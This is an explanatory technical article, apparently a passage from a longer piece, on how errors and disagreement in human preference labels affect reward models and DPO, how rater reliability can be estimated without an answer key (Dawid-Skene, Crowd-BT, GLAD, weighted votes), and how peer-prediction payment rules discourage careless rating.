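Wu also trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The average margin halved at 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. According to the algebra for random flips, small margins should halve at 25% and large ones earlier, so Gemma's margin halved later than predicted. But the algebra assumes that the model fits the recorded choices perfectly, which a single pass through the data may not achieve.

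Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and did not reach chance until 50%. Wu cites an earlier study that found reward models robust to random flips below 30% to 40%, and the accuracy results alone would probably support that finding.

One reason measured accuracy changes so little is that the test labels contain errors too. The flip formula also applies to them, so the measured change is the real change multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of test labels that are wrong. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong. If those errors are random, the measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a real fall of about 6.

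A bigger reason is that accuracy reflects only the net change. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model reversed its choice on 11.3% of the test pairs, compared with the model trained on the original labels. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. These reversals are variance in practice, though some might have happened anyway because training is partly random.

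Flipping labels also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Length may be easier to learn from unreliable labels than subtler qualities are.

### Random and patterned errors

The type of error matters at least as much as the number of errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, where raters mark the strength of a preference on a seven-level scale. Even when they moved every label up or down by one level, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse the preference.

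Replacing labels with random ones reduced accuracy more, to 0.804 with 25% of labels replaced, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. Fewer labels are reversed than replaced, because only three of the seven levels point the opposite way from any given preference. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of all labels. The drop at 25% may be partly chance. Shifting 75% of the labels by one level gave 0.808, and shifting all of them gave 0.846, so results seem to vary by a few points for no obvious reason.

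Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on two versions of Anthropic's data. They flipped labels at random in one version, and in the other they flipped them based on response length so that the data favored shorter responses.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips by length |
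|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

The individual figures fluctuate, but every result for flips by length is below every result for random flips. Flipping 10% of labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. Random flips mostly cancel out, while flips by length all push the model towards the same simple rule. In a pool of 20 raters, two people who share R4's possible taste for short answers would supply 10% of the labels. They would probably do less harm than this, since they would still agree with the others on many comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also tests flips that depend on the responses, and finds that accuracy drops sharply and that DPO is among the most sensitive methods.

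Studies appear to conflict on how much errors on close calls matter. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and this nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. For DeBERTa, reversing the small-margin labels changed the model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin labels. But *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compared uniform random flips with two kinds of error that fall mainly on close calls, and found no significant difference at the same overall error rate.

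The likely explanation is that the experiments altered close calls differently. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the label on a close call can be nearly random, but the better response always has at least an even chance of being chosen. Wu reversed the label on every close call, so those labels were consistently wrong. Raters' real mistakes are probably closer to random, since participants in the memory study repeated little more than half of their slight preferences. Wu's result therefore applies more to raters who share a wrong rule for close calls, such as always picking the longer response, than to raters who guess.

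### From the reward model to the language model

Disagreement does damage when it changes how the reward model ranks responses. A smaller margin does little harm by itself. If a developer asks a model for 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, halving all the rewards doesn't change which one is kept. In reinforcement learning, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength $\tau$, so the developer can compensate by lowering $\tau$.

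Wu tested the ranking by using each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Its own picks beat a random response by 0.335 on its scale, and that advantage shrank as the flip rate rose, reaching about zero at 50%. The comparison favors the original labels because the scoring model was trained on them. More worryingly, every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement even where there was none.

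The clearest results on finished language models come from experiments with DPO. Gao and colleagues generated labels with a large reward model that they treated as the truth, added errors to the labels, and used them to train a model with 770 million parameters. They then measured how often it beat the model they had started from. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's abstract mentions only the larger drop, so readers may assume it applies at every error rate.

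The curve has roughly the shape predicted by $(1-2e)^2$. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it. Training still helped at a 45% error rate, with a win rate above 50%. This is plausible because the summarization data had about 93,000 posts and the researchers made four pairs from each. Even if each label carried only 1% of the information in a clean label, the full set would carry as much as several thousand clean labels.

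Wang, Liu and colleagues tested newer models at three flip rates, with GPT-5 as the judge. For the reward models, the starting model wrote 20 responses and the reward model picked one. For DPO, the trained model wrote its own response. The table shows how often these responses beat the starting model's ordinary output, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model and task | Reward model, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
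|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by an average of 4.4 points for the reward models and 7.1 points for DPO. Flipping 40% instead of 20% lowered each by about 10 more points. The same paper tests loss functions designed to resist flipped labels, and these kept more of the improvement.

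The 20% and 40% flips are added to errors already in the data, whereas the rates in the experiment by Gao and colleagues are totals. If 15% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the total to 29% rather than 35%, because some flips correct an existing error. Flipping 40% would bring it to 43%, where each label on a close call keeps about 2% of its information. With Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogue and 40% of labels flipped, the reward model's pick lost to the ordinary output more often than it won.

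## How can a rater's reliability be estimated without an answer key?

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a majority vote. Whatever most raters chose counts as correct, and each rater's score is the share of comparisons in which they chose it, as in the last column of the table for R1 to R5. The flaw is that every vote counts equally, so R3, who always chose left, influenced the result of comparison 8 as much as anyone else. If many raters in a pool click without reading and only a few are careful, the majority is little better than a coin flip.

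Weighting raters' votes by reliability would help. Reliability can be estimated without the right answers because how often raters agree with each other depends on how accurate they are.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose each comparison has a right answer and three raters make their mistakes independently, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. The first two agree $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time. The first and third agree 58% of the time, and the second and third 56%. A developer sees only these three agreement rates, but they are enough to work backwards. Write $A_{12}$ for twice the agreement rate between raters 1 and 2, minus one. It equals $(2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies, so

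$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{A_{12}\,A_{13}}{A_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

The square root is 0.8, which gives $a_1 = 0.9$, the correct accuracy. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of this formula to get starting values for a more precise method.

The calculation needs three raters because two give only one agreement rate, which doesn't show who is responsible for the disagreements. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first rater 10% accurate, and the agreement rates can't rule that out.

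### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. In its model, each item $i$ has a hidden true label, and each possible label $t$ has a frequency $f_t$, the share of items for which it is the true label. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater answers $k$ when the true label is $t$.

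The true labels and the confusion matrices are both unknown, so the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices. This procedure, called expectation-maximization (EM), usually starts from the majority vote.

The expectation step takes the current confusion matrices as given and computes the probability of each possible true label for each item. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, the probability that the truth is $t$ is

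$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{f_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} f_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The probability that $t$ is the true label is the frequency of $t$ times each rater's chance of answering as they did if $t$ were true, scaled so that the probabilities of all labels sum to one.

The maximization step takes those probabilities as given and updates the confusion matrices and frequencies:

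$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad f_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}$$

The first formula estimates the share of rater $j$'s items with true label $t$ that the rater labeled $k$. Since the true labels are uncertain, it weights each item by $\gamma_{it}$. The second formula averages $\gamma_{it}$ over all $N$ items.

Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, and the process stops when the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". It can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting point.

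Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with known answers. The table shows each method's error rate when the Dawid-Skene model started from the majority vote.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Dog breeds | 9 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 6 | 26.9% | 15.7% |
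| Quality of documents | 5 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

It won every time, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Some rival methods did much worse than a plain majority vote. One got 39.8% of the sentence task wrong, presumably because it relied on assumptions that real raters don't meet. These tasks also suit the model better than most preference data does, because items such as bird photos have correct labels, while there may be no correct choice between two poems about goldfish.

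The same two steps work for preference labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies them with three possible labels (left, right and tie), and RE-PO uses similar steps inside language model training. The first paper defines a rater's reliability as the average of the diagonal of the confusion matrix, where each diagonal entry is the probability that the rater answers correctly for a given true label. With three labels, someone who answers at random scores about 0.33, so a score of 0.5 is better than chance.

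### How much should each vote count?

With two labels, the model becomes simpler if each rater has one accuracy $a$ that is the same whichever response is better. Suppose left and right are equally likely to be correct. A vote for left from a rater with accuracy $a$ multiplies the odds in favor of left by $a/(1-a)$, and a vote for right divides them by the same number. Independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and each rater's vote gets the weight

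$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The best decision is the response with the larger total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this result to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. No other rule can be wrong less often, because the weighted vote always picks the response that, if correct, would make the observed votes more probable.

A rater who is correct 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is correct 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one vote from the first outweighs five from the second. At 50% the weight is zero. Below 50% it is negative, so a vote for the left response counts as evidence for the right one.

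The gap between good and mediocre raters is even larger when measured by their effect on the chance of a wrong decision. Berend and Kontorovich show that this chance falls roughly exponentially with the sum of $(a - \tfrac12)\,w$ over the raters, so one rater with 90% accuracy contributes as much as about 22 raters with 60% accuracy.

### One round with the five raters

R5 agreed with the majority on all eight comparisons, so R5's estimated accuracy would be 100% and R5's weight would be infinite. R5 would then decide every comparison alone and always be scored as correct, so EM's estimates would never change. A common fix is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record, which makes the estimated accuracy (correct + 1)/(n + 2).

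| Rater | Smoothed accuracy | Weight | Comparison 7 | Comparison 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | L | R |
| R2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | R | L |
| R3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | L | L |
| R4 | 0.2 | −1.39 | L | R |
| R5 | 0.9 | 2.20 | L | L |
| **Confidence in left** | | | **77%** | **98%** |

In comparison 7, four raters chose left and only R2 chose right. The weights for left add up to $1.39 + 0.41 - 1.39 + 2.20 = 2.60$ (summed before rounding), and the weight for right is 1.39. The logistic function converts the difference, 1.22, into 77% confidence in left. In comparison 8, the raters split three to two in favor of left, but confidence in left is 98% because the weights for left add up to 3.99 and those for right cancel out. Confidence is higher in the closer vote because R4's weight is negative, so R4's vote counts against the option R4 chose. R4 chose left in comparison 7, which lowered confidence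 in left, and right in comparison 8, which raised it. The negative weight may not be justified, since R4 may simply have different taste.

The maximization step now updates the accuracies. R1's falls to 0.78 and R2's rises to 0.82, mostly because comparison 7 is no longer certain and they voted on opposite sides of it. With the new weights, the probability that left is correct on comparison 7 drops to 61%. It falls to 49% a round later and eventually settles at about 19%, even though the raters voted four to one for left. R2 finishes with the highest accuracy, 0.88, and R5 falls to 0.82.

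This happens because R4 chose the opposite of R2 every time. When reversed, R4's votes are identical to R2's, and the model counts them as a second independent opinion. Eight comparisons are far too few to justify that much confidence in any rater, so it wouldn't be a good idea to trust the final answer here over the majority.

The single accuracy also overrates R3. A full confusion matrix separates the comparisons where left was better from those where right was better, and R3 answered left in both cases. With one imaginary answer of each kind added to each row, R3's estimated chance of answering left is 6/7 when left is correct and 4/5 when right is. A vote for left from R3 therefore multiplies the odds that left is better by only 1.07, compared with 1.5 in the table. The full matrix requires estimating one more number for each rater.

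### From hidden labels to rewards

Dawid and Skene's model treats each comparison as a separate puzzle. It can't represent one response being much better than another, and it makes no use of the fact that a response that wins one comparison will probably do well in the next. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, addressed both problems by adding rater scores to the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, called Crowd-BT, rater $j$ records the true preference with probability $\eta_j$ and the reverse with probability $1 - \eta_j$. If the left response has a reward that is higher by $\Delta$, the chance that the rater chooses it is

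$$P_j(\text{left}) = \eta_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1 - \eta_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is the formula for random flips with a separate flip rate for each rater. When $\eta_j$ is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the rewards are, so rater $j$'s labels don't affect the fitted rewards. When $\eta_j$ is close to zero, the labels count in reverse. Fitting the model works much like EM. It alternates between finding the best rewards for the current values of $\eta_j$ and finding the best values of $\eta_j$ for those rewards.

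Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters who gave 4,000 labels on 400 pairs. When the raters were right two thirds of the time on average, ordinary Bradley-Terry put 80.0% of all pairs in the correct order and Crowd-BT put 86.9%. When they were right only half the time on average, ordinary Bradley-Terry fell to 54.2%, barely better than guessing, but Crowd-BT still ordered 84.9% correctly. This is possible because such a pool contains some good raters and some who are usually wrong, and Crowd-BT can use the labels from both.

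The gain on real labels was much smaller. In a test with 624 raters and 12,728 comparisons of how hard two documents are to read, Crowd-BT's best result was 69.8%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry on all the labels and 67.0% after taking a majority vote on each pair. The raters were already fairly good, which left less to correct. In the fitted model, about half of them also had perfect scores, but many of those scores are probably luck because each rater had only about 20 labels.

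Each document in that test appeared in about 52 comparisons, which gave the model plenty of evidence about it. In preference data for language models, a response often appears in only one comparison. A reward model then has to connect the comparisons by learning from other prompts what raters tend to prefer. But if the reward model is large enough to memorize the labels, every rater will seem to be right.

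The main alternative to a flip probability is the rater-specific $\beta_j$ that multiplies the reward difference. It controls how quickly a rater's choices become predictable as that difference grows. The two approaches describe different kinds of unreliable rater. The table shows the chance of choosing the better response.

| Reward difference | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 20% flip probability | Steepness of 0.5 |
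|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The two unreliable raters look almost the same on close calls. On easy comparisons, the rater with low steepness is nearly always right, while the rater with a flip probability is still wrong one time in five. Low steepness describes someone who tries but can't see small differences, and a flip probability describes someone who sometimes clicks without reading. Real raters probably do some of each. Participants in the memory study were less consistent on close calls, but they also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

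Chen and colleagues also tested a model in which raters differ in their variance, which works like steepness, and it reached 68.6% on the reading task. They object that it can't distinguish people who answer at random from people who reliably answer wrong. A variance can't be negative, so the model can at best treat someone who is always wrong as answering at random. Letting $\beta_j$ go below zero solves this. Liu and colleagues point out a harder problem, which is that the model uses one number for every kind of prompt, though a rater may be excellent on cooking questions and very poor on code. Some newer models let $\beta_j$ vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background, but each extra number requires more labels to estimate.

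### Hard and easy comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a rater is equally likely to be wrong on every item with the same true label. Suppose half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, and five raters are always right on the easy ones and right 60% of the time on the hard ones. Each rater's overall accuracy is 80%. If they split three to two, the model uses that overall figure and gives the majority an 80% chance of being right. But the raters never disagree on easy comparisons, so this one must be hard, and the majority has only a 60% chance of being right.

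The scores also become less accurate if a developer sends the hard comparisons to its best raters, because they will get more of those wrong than weaker raters get wrong on easy ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* argues that estimating the answers and the raters' reliability together prevents this unfairness. Joint estimation can only help a little, because when the model assigns equal probability to both answers, everyone who labeled that comparison gets half credit, so a rater with mostly such comparisons will still get a low score.

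GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each rater an ability $\alpha_j$ and each item an easiness $s_i$, and set the probability of a correct answer to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\, s_i)$$

Easiness is always positive. When it is near zero, even the best rater is guessing, and when it is large, almost anyone with positive ability gets the item right. A rater who reverses the answers has negative ability. GLAD's formula is the steepness model with easiness in place of the size of the reward difference. However, GLAD estimates easiness separately for each item, while a reward model infers it from the text of the responses.

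To show that difficulty matters, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labeling 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Every rater was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper describes 25 good raters for each bad one, but the ratio must be reversed, because a majority vote among 48 good raters would almost never be wrong. The majority vote's error rate makes sense if only about two of the 50 raters were good. The simulation therefore shows the gain from identifying two experts when the other raters are close to guessing on hard images. The gain would be smaller with an ordinary pool of raters.

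On real data, 20 people judged whether the smiles in 160 photos showed enjoyment or politeness. GLAD matched two certified experts on 78.1% of the photos, while majority vote matched them on 71.9%. The photos had about 22 labels each. MultiPref has only four labels per comparison, so an estimate of each comparison's difficulty would be very rough. A developer could instead estimate one difficulty for each type of prompt, or use the strength of preference that raters reported.

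### When every label is reversed

The negative square root in the three-rater example is an instance of a general problem. If we take any solution, swap left and right in all the hidden answers, and replace each accuracy $a$ with $1 - a$, the recorded labels are exactly as probable as before. For the five raters, a solution in which R4 is an expert and R1, R2 and R5 are nearly always wrong fits just as well. The steepness model has the same problem, since reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta_j$ leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

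The labels alone can't determine which of the two solutions is right, so methods usually assume that most raters are better than chance. Starting EM from the majority vote builds in this assumption. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues model each rater with a single accuracy, they reverse all the estimated accuracies if the average is below chance. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the user guide for the statistical programming language Stan, recommends a prior that favors accurate raters. A prior is a set of starting beliefs that works like imaginary data. With two labels, the suggested values amount to five imaginary correct answers for every wrong one.

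The assumption that most raters are usually right fails if most of them misread the instructions. When the simulated raters in the Crowd-BT study were right only a third of the time on average, the method put just 10.9% of pairs in the correct order. It recovered most of the ranking in reverse, and so did worse than ordinary Bradley-Terry, which ordered 17.1% of pairs correctly. When each rater's starting score came from five gold items, accuracy rose to 89.7%. Five items provide very little information about an individual rater, but across the group they were enough to show that most raters were wrong more often than right.

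Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without gold items could treat a comparison as gold if more than ten people labeled it and at least 90% agreed. That may help find a few bad raters, but if most of the group misread the instructions and reversed their labels, they will agree on wrong answers and this method won't detect it.

### Raters who copy one another

All of these models assume that, for a given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. The tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that this assumption allows the expectation step to multiply the raters' probabilities together. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) argues that the assumption is reasonable because online workers generally don't know one another and often live far apart.

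Raters who don't know one another can still give the same wrong answers. They may paste the comparison into the same chatbot, or all pick the longer response when they are in a hurry. Suppose three of five raters copy from a source that is right 60% of the time, and the other two work independently and are right 80% of the time. The three copiers always form the majority, so each independent rater agrees with the majority only $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of the time. If EM starts from the majority vote, it therefore scores the copiers near 100% and the independent raters near 56%, and later rounds give the copiers' labels even more weight.

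Gold items would expose the copiers, because they would get only 60% right. A developer could also look for pairs of raters who agree more often than their accuracies would predict. Two independent raters with 80% accuracy should agree on about 68% of comparisons, so a pair that agrees on 95% is worth investigating. This check needs many shared comparisons, but most pairs of raters in a dataset like MultiPref have only a few.

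Reliable scores also depend on having enough raters per comparison. If a comparison has only one label, there is no other label to check it against. With only two raters in total, there are more unknowns than the data can determine, so the result depends on the starting values and the prior. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the Dawid-Skene method on labels from two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. This gave the method a sensible starting point, but the two models' labels alone couldn't have corrected a bad one.

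### Raters with few labels

Even with a perfect answer key, a score based on a small number of labels is imprecise. If a rater's true accuracy is $a$, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a rater who is 75% accurate, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.061 with 50 labels and 0.022 with 400. With 50 labels, the rater could easily score anywhere from 63% to 87%. The log-odds weight would then range from 0.53 to 1.90, so chance alone might make the same person's votes count more than three times as much. With 400 labels, the range of scores is 71% to 79%. For MultiPref's average of 184 labels, the standard error would be about 0.032. All of these errors are larger when the correct answers must also be estimated.

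Ranking raters by their scores exaggerates the effect of chance. If 200 raters all had a true accuracy of 75% and gave 50 labels each, the best would still score around 90% and the worst around 57%. A developer who dismissed the bottom ten would lose raters who were as accurate as the rest.

The usual remedy is to shrink each score toward the average of the group, and to shrink it more when the rater has fewer labels. If the group's average accuracy is $\mu$, the shrunken score is

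$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{correct} + m\mu}{n + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of imaginary labels, answered at the group's average accuracy. Take a new rater with five labels, two of them correct, in a group that averages 75%. The raw accuracy is 40%, which gives a negative weight, so the method would reverse this person's votes on the strength of three mistakes. With $m = 20$, the score becomes $(2 + 15)/(5 + 20) = 68\%$, and the weight is 0.75. For a rater with 400 labels and the same raw accuracy, the score would be 42%, because there is now much more evidence that something is wrong.

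The right $m$ depends on how much raters' true accuracies differ. A value of 20 fits a group whose true accuracies typically lie within about nine percentage points of the average. If raters are more alike, $m$ should be larger. The Stan guide suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates the average and the spread from all the raters together, so the developer doesn't have to guess them. The smoothing used for the five raters is the special case $m = 2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, which pulls each estimate toward 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, instead of toward the group's average.

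Berend and Kontorovich compared three ways to weight a committee of five whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Log-odds weights from raw accuracies needed about 60 checked answers per person before they did better than a cruder weight, the raw accuracy minus one half. Log-odds weights from smoothed accuracies beat both at every sample size.

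## Can raters be scored against one another, and what happens when pay depends on the score?

The Dawid-Skene model and similar models treat a rater's error rate as fixed. That is reasonable if raters don't know about the score or have nothing to gain from it. Once the score affects their pay, they have a reason to give whatever answers raise it, whether or not they have read the responses. Peer prediction methods score people against one another without an answer key, and are designed to make careful, honest answers pay best.

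### Agreement above chance

The simplest rule pays two raters one point each whenever they choose the same response. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so careful raters like them would earn an average of about 0.73 points per comparison. If all raters see the responses in the same order and always click left, they earn a full point each time without reading anything. A rater who alone switched to answering honestly would earn less, because honest answers would sometimes fail to match the others.

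Dasgupta and Ghosh published a fix for this in 2013. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, restate it and extend it. For two raters, the rule works like this:

1. Take a comparison that both raters labeled, and give each a point if they agree.
2. Take two other comparisons, one that the first rater labeled and one that the second rater labeled. Subtract a point if those two answers match.

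The raters don't know which comparisons can earn them points and which can lose them points. Two people who always click left gain a point in the first step and lose it in the second, because their answers match both times. R1 and R2 both chose left on comparison 1, which also earns a point. They keep it if the penalty step draws R1's answer to comparison 3 (left) and R2's answer to comparison 4 (right), because those answers don't match.

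Over many comparisons, the average bonus is the observed agreement $P_o$, and the average penalty is the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$. The score is therefore $P_o - P_e$, the top half of Cohen's kappa. The table scores the other four raters against R1. (The last column uses a different rule, explained below.)

| Rater | Agreement with R1 | Expected by chance | Score | Score with a sign matrix for the pair |
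|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| R5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

R3, who always chose left, agreed with the majority five times out of eight but earns nothing here. R4 loses points for disagreeing.

### The Correlated Agreement mechanism

The rule works less well when raters have more than two options. On HelpSteer2's seven-level scale, two raters earn nothing if one marks a response as "slightly better" and the other marks it as "better", even though they nearly agree. Shnayder and colleagues show that this gives raters a reason to merge neighboring answers. Two people who grade essays from 1 to 5 would earn more if both reported a 1 whenever they thought an essay deserved a 1 or a 2.

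Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, starts from a table called the Delta matrix. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, it compares how often the two raters give those answers to the same item with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

The score matrix $S$ has a 1 wherever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and a 0 elsewhere. The payment rule stays the same, except that a "match" now means any pair of answers with a 1 in the score matrix. For essay grades, equal or neighboring grades might have a 1 and all other pairs a 0. A 2 and a 3 then count as a match, so the graders don't need to merge them. In practice, different grades often have a positive $\Delta_{ij}$. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. On every question with four or five possible grades, some pairs of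 different grades occurred together more often than chance. The same was true of about two thirds of the questions with three grades.

The mechanism is "informed truthful", meaning that no combination of strategies earns raters more on average than everyone answering honestly, and that any combination in which someone ignores the items earns strictly less. This holds because honest raters earn the sum of all the positive entries of $\Delta$. Any other way of answering earns the sum of some selection of entries, which cannot exceed the sum of the positive ones. Someone who always gives the same answer earns the sum of whole rows or columns of $\Delta$, which is always zero.

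For R1 and R4, the matrices are

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} -0.125 & 0.125 \\ 0.125 & -0.125 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

With this score matrix, R4 earns points for disagreeing with R1, and R4's score becomes +0.25, the same as R2's. Consistent disagreement is informative, but R4 would earn the same score whether the disagreement came from different taste or from misreading the instructions.

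The original proof also doesn't cover this use of the mechanism, because it assumes that the same score matrix is right for every pair of raters. With two possible answers, that means any two raters agree more often than chance. R4 doesn't fit this assumption, so a developer who used one matrix for everyone would give R4 a score of −0.25.

When a separate matrix is estimated for each pair, raters can earn points for chance patterns if the same labels determine both the matrix and the score. Shnayder and colleagues avoid this by splitting the items in half and scoring each half with the matrix from the other. If we split the eight comparisons into the first four and the last four, R5 still scores 0.375 against R1, but R2 and R4 both drop to zero. R4 drops because it disagrees with R1 on all of the first four comparisons but shows no relationship with R1 on the last four. The number of shared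 items that guarantees a reliable matrix grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so the guarantee requires about 43 times as many items for a seven-level scale as for a choice between two. Most pairs of raters in MultiPref share only two or three comparisons.

### Comparisons that depend on one another

These mechanisms treat every item as a separate draw from the same source, but comparisons aren't always separate. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, so one comparison can help predict another. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) turns this into a payment rule. Suppose a rater prefers A to B. This suggests that A is good and B is bad, so a third response, C, will probably beat B and lose to A. The rule uses the answers of two other raters, one who compared C with B and one who compared C with A. The original rater gains two points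 if C beat B and A beat C, loses two if both results were reversed, and gets nothing otherwise.

Suppose everyone shares the same ranking of three responses, nobody makes mistakes, and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand. Of the three rankings that put A above B, two put C above B and one puts C above A. An honest rater earns 2/3 of a point on average, and one who reports the opposite loses the same amount. If everyone always picks the first response named, the bonus and the penalty cancel.

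Each rater needs to label only one comparison, but other raters must have compared both responses in it with a third. Ordinary preference data often has only two responses per prompt, so a developer would have to generate another response and pay for more comparisons.

*Carrot and Stick* tests the rule on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The main test uses 249 women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same region and spent more than five minutes on the ranking. Over 75% would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. A version for social networks, which rewards people for agreeing more with friends than with strangers, gave a similar result when tested on whether users of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga.

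The survey didn't pay people by this rule, so the test shows only that real answers would have scored better than random ones. The researchers also deliberately chose a narrow group, because the theory assumes that raters have similar tastes. They consider this assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language models' responses, but the disagreements over length in MultiPref suggest that it often isn't.

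A newer paper, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), returns to plain agreement. Each rater ranks several responses. For every pair of responses, a rater gains a point if another rater put them in the same order and loses a point if not. Four responses form six pairs, so if two raters' rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent responses, each rater scores $5 - 1 = 4$.

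With just two responses, the rule pays a point for agreement and deducts one for disagreement. Raters could still plan to always click left, so the paper proposes shuffling the order of the responses separately for each rater. Two people who always click left then choose the same response only half the time and earn nothing on average. Shuffling is easy, and a developer can do it with any payment rule.

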